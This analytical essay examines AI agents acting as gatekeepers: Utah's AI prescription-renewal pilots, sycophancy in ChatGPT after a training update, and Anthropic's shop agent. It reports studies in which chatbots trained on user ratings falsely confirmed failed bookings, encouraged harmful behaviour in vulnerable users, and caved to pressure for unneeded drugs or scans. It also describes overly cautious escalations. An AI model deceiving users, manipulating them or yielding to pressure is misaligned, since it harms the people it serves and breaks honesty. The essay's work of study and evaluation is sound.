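In phase one, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews each renewal before the pharmacy gets it. In phase two, the agent sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and doctors review all of them afterward. In phase three, doctors review only 5–10% of renewals each month.

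Under the original agreement, the pilot would move to phase two after 250 patients and to phase three after another 1,000. The state has since tightened the first step, so each group of drugs now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the office's approval.

Fierce Healthcare found the pilot still in phase one after seven months. Its initial 12-month term ended in October 2026. The office can extend it, but the extension is not automatic, according to the FAQ.

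### The first five months

In May, Utah released results from the first five months, which TechTarget covered in *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two found renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the agent recommended it. The agent passed the other 28% of requests to a doctor, as ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* also reports, and doctors called 31% of these escalations overly cautious.

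For every 1,000 requests, that comes to roughly:

| Agent's decision | Doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| | First doctor questioned it, second found it appropriate | 43 |
| | Neither found it appropriate | 22 |
| Escalate (280) | Doctor agreed | 193 |
| | Doctor called it overly cautious | 87 |

The agent did not approve about 87 renewals that a doctor would have approved, and it approved between 22 and 65 that a doctor would not have. Most of its disagreements with doctors were therefore on the side of caution, the opposite of what happened at Done. Even the 22 aren't necessarily wrongful approvals, because the doctors were judging from the information the agent had collected, and another question or a lab result might have justified the renewal.

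The 97% figure is too high, however, because only the approvals that the first doctor questioned went to a second one. The second review could therefore turn a disagreement into an agreement, but never the reverse. Cerebral's chart reviews were one-sided in the same way.

Suppose the second doctor had reviewed all 720 recommendations and questioned 65 of them, as the first did. Both doctors questioned 22, so the second would have questioned another 43 that the first had accepted. Both would then have accepted only 612 of the 720, or 85%. The agent would score 97% for the same decisions if either doctor's approval is enough, 91% if only one doctor reviews them, and 85% if both must approve.

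None of these figures is obviously the right one, because doctors differ among themselves. *Healthcare AI*, the state's slide presentation to its medical board, noted this disagreement and reported that reviewers agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with each other. Disputed cases alone can't establish that. Measuring how often doctors agree with each other requires a second doctor to review a random sample of all the cases, preferably without knowing what the agent or the first doctor decided.

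The doctors also relied on the agent's notes. If a patient forgot to mention a recent hospital stay, neither the agent nor the doctor would have known about it, and they would have agreed on the wrong answer. Fierce Healthcare cautions that the sample was small and that the figures came from Doctronic's own physicians.

What happens to the 22 depends on the phase. In phase one, a doctor can stop a doubtful renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, the patient might already have the pills when a doctor first reads the case. In phase three, doctors would review a 5–10% sample, so they would see only one or two of the 22.

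### Tuning the agent to approve more

Adam Oskowitz, a doctor and Doctronic's other chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications in response to the overly cautious decisions. If the agent approved the requests in all 87 of those decisions and changed nothing else, its approval rate would rise from 72% to about 81%.

This would be a clear case of correcting a threshold that was too high, because a doctor has judged each of the 87 escalated renewals to be safe. It would also save the company money. If a doctor spends five minutes on each escalation at $120 an hour, the 87 escalations cost $870, more than a fifth of the $4,000 that 1,000 renewals bring in. Since there is both a medical and a financial reason for Oskowitz's plan, it is hard to tell from the plan which one is behind it.

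The agent can't identify which escalations are unnecessary, because it wouldn't have escalated those requests if it could. Loosening its escalation criteria in general will also let through some of the 193 requests that the doctor thought it was right to escalate.

The trade is less favorable for users than it looks, because an escalated patient still gets a decision, only later. If avoiding the wait is worth $50 to each of the 87, the total benefit is $4,350. One wrongful approval that did $9,000 of harm, as in the earlier example, would outweigh that benefit. For a milder drug, where a mistake does $500 of harm, users would still come out ahead with as many as eight mistakes. The agent should therefore have stricter thresholds for riskier drugs, such as blood thinners, than for milder ones, such as allergy tablets.

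The state told the medical board that the agent's caution was "good". Escalating too often is the safer error while doctors are available to handle the extra cases. But the agent can't keep sending doctors 28% of its cases if it is to relieve a shortage of them.

Doctronic could show whether its tuning works before using the adjusted agent on patients. Its agreement requires it to log every decision, so it could run the adjusted agent on the requests from the first five months. A well-tuned version would approve most of the 87, few of the 193 and fewer of the 22 than before. If it approved more requests in every category, the tuning would only have made it more lenient.

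The state could require such a test after every significant change. The agreement provides for Doctronic to keep updating the system, including by feeding clinical outcomes back into its training, but does not require an updated agent to return to phase one. An agent that qualified for less oversight by being cautious could later become more lenient, when doctors were reading at most one case in ten.

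### What 250 reviewed cases can establish

Even a perfect record in phase one would leave a good deal of uncertainty. If an agent's true error rate is e, the chance of finding no errors in n cases is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If the true error rate were 1.2%, doctors reviewing 250 renewals would have about a 5% chance of finding no errors. So even if they find none, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%, or 1,200 wrongful approvals per 100,000 renewals. When a review finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives approximately this upper limit.

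| Cases reviewed with no errors | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |

Rare but serious errors are the hardest to catch. If the agent makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 renewals, a review of 250 renewals has a 78% chance of containing no such mistake.

Under the original agreement, those 250 patients could have been spread over about 190 drugs, an average of little more than one per drug. An error-free record would have depended mostly on the drugs patients requested most, such as statins, and provided almost no evidence about the riskier ones. Counting 250 prescriptions within each group of drugs is much better, although a group could still contain one common drug and several rare ones.

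The first two rows of the table apply to phase three. If the agent handles 1,000 renewals a month, doctors will review 50 to 100 of them. Over a year they would review 600 to 1,200, which is enough to be useful, but only if the agent stays the same. Each time the company tunes it, the earlier reviews become weaker evidence of how it behaves now.

All of this also assumes that the doctors recognize errors. Reviewing more cases can't correct for a doctor who is too lenient or for information that the agent never collected.

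### Legion Health and Nolla Health

Utah has set more specific rules for the companies that followed. Legion Health's agent renews psychiatric maintenance drugs, such as antidepressants, but not antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. It must hand the patient to a human if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. According to a summary by the Utah Department of Commerce, the agent must reach more than 98% agreement with doctors on its first 250 decisions and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

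Unlike the other two agents, Nolla Health's can issue a first prescription, for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a first stage of 100 patients, in which a doctor approves each prescription, and a second stage of 500, in which doctors review prescriptions after the agent issues them. After the second stage, doctors review a sample. The state requires at least 95% agreement and no missed exclusions before the second stage can begin, according to its FAQ.

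| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent decides | Renewals of about 190 drugs | Renewals of psychiatric drugs | First prescriptions and refills for acne |
| Reviewed in advance | 250 prescriptions per drug group | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Reviewed afterward | 1,000 patients | 1,000 requests | 500 patients |
| Agreement required | No figure in the agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

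Doctronic's results would fail Legion's first test by any measure. Legion can have at most four disagreements in 250 decisions. Doctronic would have had 22 or 23 at 91% agreement, and seven or eight at 97%. It would pass Nolla's test at 97% but not at 91%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since Doctronic's agent handles many more kinds of drugs, and a request for more information is a mild disagreement. But it shows that a required percentage means little until the state specifies who counts as agreeing. If escalations count too, the first doctor agreed with 848 of Doctronic's 1,000 decisions, or about 85%.

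Legion's test is reasonably good at separating agents that doctors agree with more often from those they agree with less. An agent with a true agreement rate of 99% would pass the first stage about 89% of the time, while one with a rate of 97% would pass only about 13% of the time. Nolla's first stage is much weaker, because an agent with a 3% error rate could still get through 100 patients without an error.

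Nolla has a different safeguard against lenient reviewers. According to the FAQ, two independent doctors must both approve each prescription in the first stage, so either one can stop it. In Doctronic's published figures, one doctor's approval was enough to count a renewal as appropriate. (ASCO AI in Oncology mentions only one doctor for Nolla, and the two accounts also differ on how often doctors review its later prescriptions.)

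A first prescription is a harder decision than a renewal because no doctor has already confirmed the diagnosis. Nolla's agent works from photographs of the patient's face and the patient's answers to questions. To limit potential harm, the state allows the agent to prescribe only creams and other topical treatments from a preapproved set. The agent must turn away or escalate cases involving minors, pregnant patients or severe acne. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the agent's recommendations in earlier use.

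Like Cerebral and Done, it earns revenue from subscriptions, though its subscription is much cheaper. The Utah plan starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). Athletech News described an earlier US plan that cost $59 a month and included the creams.

Even a small fee can outweigh the operator's risk when a mistake does little harm. If a needless acne cream does the patient $200 worth of harm, counting money and irritated skin, and Nolla bears 5% of that, Nolla's expected cost is $10. Three months of the cheaper subscription would cover it, so Nolla would profit from approving everyone. But a lenient agent does less damage here than it would with stimulants, because users have less to lose.

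Utah is adding more pilots. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that three pilots approved by October, including Nolla's, could eventually run without human review. The other two, August AI (a second general refill service) and Expect Fitness (a pelvic floor therapy program), had not started by then. The state has asked its medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals.

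### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had launched. In a letter on April 20, 11 of its 14 members called on the state to suspend it immediately. They argued that each refill is a clinical decision, and that patients who keep renewing without an assessment can stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. They also wrote that "AI or other financial motivations" must not override the duty to protect patients, and that this had happened with the pilot.

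The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It denied having any interest in any company's financial outcome. It refused to suspend the pilot because a doctor was still reviewing every refill, and noted that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch.

The board and the state were partly addressing different questions. The board gave no evidence that money had influenced a decision, and the state answered only for itself, although it is the company, Doctronic, that earns money from renewals. Doctors also have a financial interest, since some charge for the appointments that automated renewals would replace. None of these interests shows that anyone acted in bad faith, but Doctronic's will still apply to every request once doctors are no longer involved in each one.

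Other critics accept the idea of AI prescribing but want systems to first meet standards comparable to the years of testing and training that doctors go through. One of them, Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Utah had in effect given a medical license to something that isn't human. In July the newspaper reported that the five people overseeing the refill program were all AI specialists and none was a doctor. Federal regulators have signaled that they don't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

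### The case for easier renewals

The state's best argument is that waits in the existing system amount to refusals for too many people. In its May memo, the state cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and notes that new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment.

The memo also argues that ordinary renewals are less careful than the medical board implied. Doctors often approve them from a queue, with little review of each patient. Utah already lets pharmacists give emergency refills without the prescriber's authorization. An agent that asks every patient about side effects and other drugs may well be more thorough than a busy doctor working through a queue.

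But the memo concedes that these comparisons aren't a complete defense. A pharmacist can see the patient and may know their history. And Doctronic's renewals are for long-term illness, where missing records matter most.

The size of the benefit is also uncertain. The memo cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medication as prescribed. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to obstacles in getting prescriptions filled, including cost, which would be about 37,500 deaths. A renewal agent could prevent only some of those, because it doesn't make the drug cheaper. In an update after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits and had received no reports of serious safety incidents.

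### What the state has changed

Utah kept the pilot running but changed its terms. It removed the heart-rhythm drug flecainide and the headache drug butalbital from the list. For blood thinners, the memo proposed that the agent ask about bleeding before each refill and escalate if the patient reports any. It also proposed a doctor's visit at about 90 days and a review twice a year after that, with current lab results on file.

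The office considered requiring access to patients' medical records but decided against it, because many of the people who most need the service have no regular doctor to supply them. It instead recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or take a free video visit, and note the reason if they decline both. This keeps the service open to people without a regular doctor, but patients who worry that their records might count against them can still withhold them.

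The change in liability alters the company's incentives the most. Doctronic's terms of service had disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In the earlier example, such a cap would have cut the operator's share of the harm from $450 to at most $200. For a patient worth $48 a year, the operator's threshold would have fallen from 0.89 to 0.76. The office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. Its FAQ now bars companies in the program from broadly disclaiming liability and requires them to carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves. Insurance makes injured patients more likely to be paid, but it also weakens the effect of liability on the company unless premiums rise with its mistakes.

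The state also set up a working group with the medical board and now sends proposals to outside clinicians before approving them. An outside security test of Doctronic found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, and the office concluded that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the risk to typical users.

Independent evaluation could settle more questions than any of these changes. By the time Fierce Healthcare wrote about the pilot, the state had started an outside review of the figures Doctronic's doctors reported, and the Utah Department of Commerce has since announced partnerships with third-party evaluators. Evaluators could avoid the bias in the 97% figure by reviewing a random sample of all the decisions. They could also test the agent on matched cases, such as two patients who take the same blood thinner when only one reports unusual bruising, and repeat the test after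 each round of tuning.

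## Chatbots trained on users' approval

Someone at Doctronic would have to decide to tune its agent to approve more requests, but training on users' ratings can make an agent more lenient without anyone deciding that it should.

The best-documented case is an update that OpenAI made to ChatGPT in April 2025. People ask ChatGPT whether their plans are sound, and endorsing a bad plan is an error much like wrongly approving a request. ChatGPT isn't strictly a gatekeeper, though, because it doesn't hand out prescriptions or refunds.

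### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, on Friday, April 25. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Users complained at once. One asked in jest whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

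OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, scoring their responses on several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

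Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. But some of the experienced staff who chatted with it reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, even though its published principles for model behavior discouraged sycophancy. It weighed the staff's concerns against the good results and launched the model because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

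On Sunday night OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to block future launches over behavioral problems even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This last change helps only if users eventually discover the model's mistakes, and someone taking a stimulant they don't need might stay satisfied for years.

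### Return visits as a measure of success

In its accounts, OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things it measures in A/B tests, but it doesn't discuss retention. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told them that in early 2023 OpenAI began tracking how often people used the chatbot, and that this was controversial inside the company. A spokesperson said OpenAI pays attention to whether users return because it "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

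Unnamed employees gave the reporters other details. Four said that people in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily to the version OpenAI chose. Three said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel before the launch to discuss that version's sycophancy. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. But if the employees are right, the company overruled a much more specific warning than it has acknowledged.

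Users' approval therefore influenced the model twice, first through the ratings used in training and then through the choice of which version to release. Nothing in either account suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted a sycophantic model, and the company withdrew this one within days. Of the three explanations, training to please fits best. If the employees' account is correct, the commercial motive also played a part, because a company that measures success by return visits will tend to see a flattering version as an improvement.

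OpenAI called the version it restored more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which would include that one. The same pressure returned after the company released GPT-5 in August 2025. The new model was less validating, and some users found it cold. In October, according to four employees, Turley told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. When OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day. Fortune (2026) reported that they objected partly because the newer model had a colder personality.

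A preference for warmth can lead to serious harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The cases involved several versions of the chatbot, so the April update alone can't explain them.

### How ratings lower a threshold that nobody chose

A developer can lower an agent's approval threshold in the same way without discussing approvals. Suppose it trains an agent to decide on refill requests. The agent writes several replies to each request, some approving and some refusing. The main reward signal gives 1 point for an appropriate approval, deducts 9 for a wrongful one and gives nothing for a refusal. The earlier examples used the same ratio of benefit to harm, so an agent trained on this signal alone would have a threshold of about 0.9.

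The developer then adds v points for each thumbs-up. Say that users give a thumbs-up to 60% of approvals and 10% of refusals. They rate the reply before they can know whether the drug was right for them, so approving earns an extra 0.5v on average for good and bad requests alike. The agent now scores higher by approving whenever

10p − 9 + 0.5v > 0, which means p > 0.9 − 0.05v.

| Points for a thumbs-up (v) | Agent's threshold |
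|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.40 |
| 18 | 0 |

At 2 points, the agent still approves a request that is 95% likely to be appropriate and refuses one that is 50% likely to be. Its answer changes only for requests that are 80% to 90% likely to be appropriate, so a developer who tests it only on clear cases will not notice the change.

The threshold also falls if the developer keeps the thumbs-up points the same but weakens the main signal, as OpenAI believes it did. With v at 2, halving the main signal lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7. If the developer then runs an A/B test, the more lenient version will probably get better ratings and more return visits, and the developer will release it and collect its users' ratings for the next round of training.

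Ratings can also improve an agent. If the main signal were too harsh and produced a threshold of 0.97, a small bonus for a thumbs-up would bring the threshold closer to 0.9. Ratings work well when users find out about mistakes before they rate. A traveler sent to the wrong city will notice the mistake, but a patient who took a needless antibiotic and recovered probably won't realize it was needless.

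### An experiment with simulated users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on user feedback can make a chatbot behave harmfully. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that is now long out of date, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models. The conversations covered therapy, travel bookings, politics and advice about risky behavior. The model behaved almost entirely safely at the start, but harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training.

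The booking conversations come closest to an agent that handles requests. The model tried to book a ticket and got an error message that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a bad rating when the model admitted the error, so after training it often told them the booking had gone through.

In the therapy conversations, the researchers made some simulated users "gameable", meaning these users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behavior such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them from cues in their background information. It encouraged their harmful behavior and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

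Such targeting would barely change an operator's overall figures. If an agent wrongly approved 10% of inappropriate requests from most people but all of those from a vulnerable 2%, its overall rate of wrongful approval would be 11.8%. Test patients would also miss the problem unless some of them posed as people who are easily influenced.

The obvious remedies worked poorly. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total. This improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks but barely reduced its harmful behavior in therapy conversations. They also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the false confirmations, but the model began talking users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Scores on standard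 tests for sycophancy and toxicity often changed little or not at all, even for the most harmful models.

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behavior, so the experiment shows how training on such ratings affects a chatbot, but not how many real people would give them. The GPT-4o update is better evidence of how real people rate chatbots because its ratings came from ChatGPT users, though the resulting behavior was milder.

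### Whether users prefer a model that agrees with them

Companies that want users to return have less reason to remove sycophancy if users like it, and Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that they do. They first gave 11 models more than 11,000 personal questions and statements, and report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The set included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of those cases.

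The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Compared with the other participants in the same experiment, those who got the sycophantic version changed as follows:

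| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | Up 62% | Down 28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply attributed to a human or an AI | 801 | Up 43% | Down 21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | Up 25% | Down 10% |

Neither the tone nor the supposed author made a significant difference to these results.

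Participants also preferred the version that took their side. In both the first and third experiments, they rated the sycophantic replies 9% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again, according to an earlier draft of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025).

In the live chat, however, the researchers compared the flattering chatbot with one instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", rather than with one that gave balanced advice. Many people would prefer a less harsh chatbot even if it didn't flatter them. The participants also only said what they intended to do, so the experiments don't measure actual retention.

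Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared an ordinary chatbot with a more flattering one. Their 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest or how much money to share. Each first indicated which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that didn't. The gap was 59 points for the more flattering version.

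People found the more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable, and weaker evidence suggested they were less willing to use it again. The ordinary chatbot's advice, though slanted, still brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend toward more sycophancy over time.

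These results are compatible with Cheng's if people like some agreement but not too much. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level users like best. That would also help explain why OpenAI's update pleased people in a small test but was mocked once its flattery became obvious.

This is less reassuring for gatekeepers than for advisers. Users can tire of praise, but someone who wants a stimulant will not tire of having the request approved. Telemedicine patients, for example, gave lower ratings when they got no prescription. An operator could remove all flattery from its agent's manner and still earn more by approving requests.

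### Simulated patients who press for drugs and scans

Human doctors prescribe more when patients ask for a drug, and AI models often do too. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a team led by Chen (not the author of the Yelp study) found that even advanced models initially complied with up to 100% of illogical medical requests. Such a request might be to replace a brand-name drug with its own generic version because the brand is unsafe.

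Peng and colleagues ran a larger test in which 19 models played an emergency doctor. A simulated patient asked for something that clinical guidelines advise against: an opioid for ordinary back pain, an antibiotic for a viral sinus infection or a CT scan for a low-risk headache. The researchers put the relevant guidelines in each model's instructions. The patient then kept pressing for ten exchanges, using one of five tactics, such as fear, stories about friends or supposed medical studies. Each model had 75 such conversations, and the share in which it gave in ranged from none to all:

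| Model playing the doctor | Gave in |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-3 Mini | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok-4, Grok-4 Fast | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 8.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.3% |
| GPT-5 | 17.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4o Mini | 46.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 4 Maverick | 88.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% |

All five tactics succeeded 35–39% of the time, so the choice of tactic mattered less than what the patient requested. The models gave in to 44% of patients who wanted a scan, 38% of those who wanted an antibiotic and 27% of those who wanted an opioid. GPT-5 never prescribed an unneeded opioid or antibiotic, but it ordered the scan in 52% of cases. Peng and colleagues suggest that the harm from opioids is more immediate and more prominent in the models' training text. If so, an agent that passes a test on dangerous drugs may still too readily approve requests whose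 harm is mostly wasted money.

Nobody earned anything from these approvals, so a revenue motive can't explain them. But an operator can take advantage of the differences between models. With the same guidelines and patients, it could get an approval rate anywhere from 0% to 100% by choosing a different model.

Every patient in the test applied pressure, so it doesn't show how many models would have agreed to a single polite request. No patient needed what they asked for, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 Mini, which clearly resisted pressure, might also have refused a scan to someone who needed one.

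Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, filled the first gap by starting each conversation without pressure. They wrote 600 five-message conversations in which a patient holds an unsafe belief, and a physician checked what the safe response to each should be. Across 20 models, 5.9% of first replies agreed with the unsafe belief. This rose to 58.5% after the patient cited personal experience, and to 75.7% by the fifth message, in which the patient demanded agreement. These figures are on the high side because Joy and Farhan counted a reply as unsafe if it supported the patient's belief, even if it included warnings.

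GPT-5.4 Mini did best, with unsafe agreement in 21.9% of its replies, and the small Gemma-3-4B did worst, at 67.9%. Telling the models not to be sycophantic reduced the average rate from 58% to 43.9%. Even with that instruction, 78% of conversations contained at least one unsafe reply. An operator can reduce unsafe agreement by changing the prompt, but that alone won't make a weak model safe.

### Costlier care without a request

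AI systems can also recommend too much care when no patient asks for it. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) describes a study in *NEJM AI* that compared doctors' care plans with those that 20 general-purpose models produced from 200 clinical notes. The models' plans cost an average of $314 a visit, against $97 for the doctors'. Extra diagnostic tests accounted for almost half of the difference. The models also recommended prescriptions and specialist referrals two to five times as often as the doctors did.

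Pressure from patients cannot explain this, because the models worked only from written notes. The researchers compared the pattern to defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Telling the models to be very reluctant to spend money reduced the excess but did not eliminate it.

Some of the extra care was justified, because nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed clinical guidelines and included something that the doctor had left out. Any operator paid by the test or the prescription could easily profit from the rest of the extra care without making the model more lenient.

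### Newer models and longer conversations

There is some evidence that developers have reduced sycophancy. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) tested how often 17 models reversed their stance on a topic. The rates ranged from 5.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7% for the much older Mistral-7B. Among the 12 models with a published capability score, the more capable ones were less sycophantic. But Peng and colleagues found no such consistent pattern. In their test, GPT-5 Mini gave in five times as often as the older and smaller GPT-4.1 Nano.

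Newer models still do badly when a user refuses to give up. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a simulated user argue with each model for up to 25 turns, adapting to its replies. The user either took a false fact for granted or asked for advice based on a stereotype. The researchers recorded how often the model ended up asserting the false claim or the stereotype itself:

| Model | False fact, within 5 turns | False fact, within 25 | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 |
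|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false facts include the 2–8% of questions that the models got wrong from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, which may have affected its own score.

Tang and colleagues examined models whose written reasoning they could read, and found the correct position in that reasoning in 50–89% of the cases where the model gave in. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and planned a correction, but left it out of the reply. More medical knowledge would therefore not fix much of the problem.

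Asking an AI agent again takes little effort. Cerebral's patients had to ask for another clinician after a refusal, but a chatbot user can just send another message. If an operator lets users keep asking until they give up, its agent's threshold for approving the twentieth request may matter more than its threshold for the first.

Models also change their answers for reasons unrelated to pressure. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) separates these changes from those caused by pressure by comparing each conversation with a control that differs only in what the user says. It tests 11 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, which are newer than those in the *MedPRESS* and *SPINE* tests.

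A developer that makes its model firmer risks more wrongful refusals, which are also faults that can be measured, as the overly cautious escalations by Doctronic's agent showed. Patients who push back are sometimes right, and sometimes they add a fact that changes the answer. In the sinusitis case that Peng and colleagues used, the patient had been ill for eight days, and the guidelines allow an antibiotic once symptoms have lasted ten. A fairer test would have half the patients insist without adding new information and the other half mention that their symptoms began twelve days ago. A good gatekeeper would keep refusing the first group and change its answer for the second.

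## AI agents that grant discounts and refunds

In 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop, where giving in to customers cost real money. By contrast, nobody had to pay when a model playing an emergency doctor ordered a needless scan.

A needless refund or discount benefits the customer at the seller's expense, unlike a needless prescription, which harms the patient. A wrongful approval in a shop is therefore one that the seller would have refused if it had known all the facts.

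### Instructions to make a profit

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, helped set it up and restocked it. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Its system prompt included an instruction to "generate profits" and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

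The customers were Anthropic employees, who soon found they could talk Claudius into discounts. It handed out numerous discount codes and let many other people use them to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

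The shop lost money partly because Claudius was careless. Its steepest loss came when Claudius bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, because it had quoted prices without looking up the cost. Claudius also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, and no customer had pressed it to do so. The discount codes and free items are better evidence of leniency than the overall loss, since Claudius granted them to people who had asked.

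Claudius did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. Like GPT-5 with opioids and scans, it was firm when the danger was obvious and much less firm when the main cost was money.

Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to do what users asked. The company offered this as speculation and did not test it, for example by giving the same shop to a model with different training. Still, it fits the behavior better than a revenue motive or overpricing does. A revenue motive can't explain the discounts, because Anthropic had told the agent to make a profit and lost money on its concessions. Some discounts build goodwill, but that hardly justifies a free tungsten cube, and it isn't plausible that the shop's earlier prices were simply too high.

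An agent can be lenient against its operator's interest, so a high approval rate alone is weak evidence that the operator wanted one. But the operator's interest affects whether the leniency gets fixed. Claudius was losing Anthropic money, so Anthropic had a reason to make it stricter. A telehealth company with an equally lenient agent would gain subscriptions from the leniency and could profit just by leaving the agent as it was, without setting a prescribing target like Cerebral's that investigators could find.

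### A manager running on the same model

In December 2025, Anthropic described its attempts to fix the shop in a second report, also called *Project Vend*. It upgraded Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also gave the agent software for tracking customers and orders, a record of what each item had cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering.

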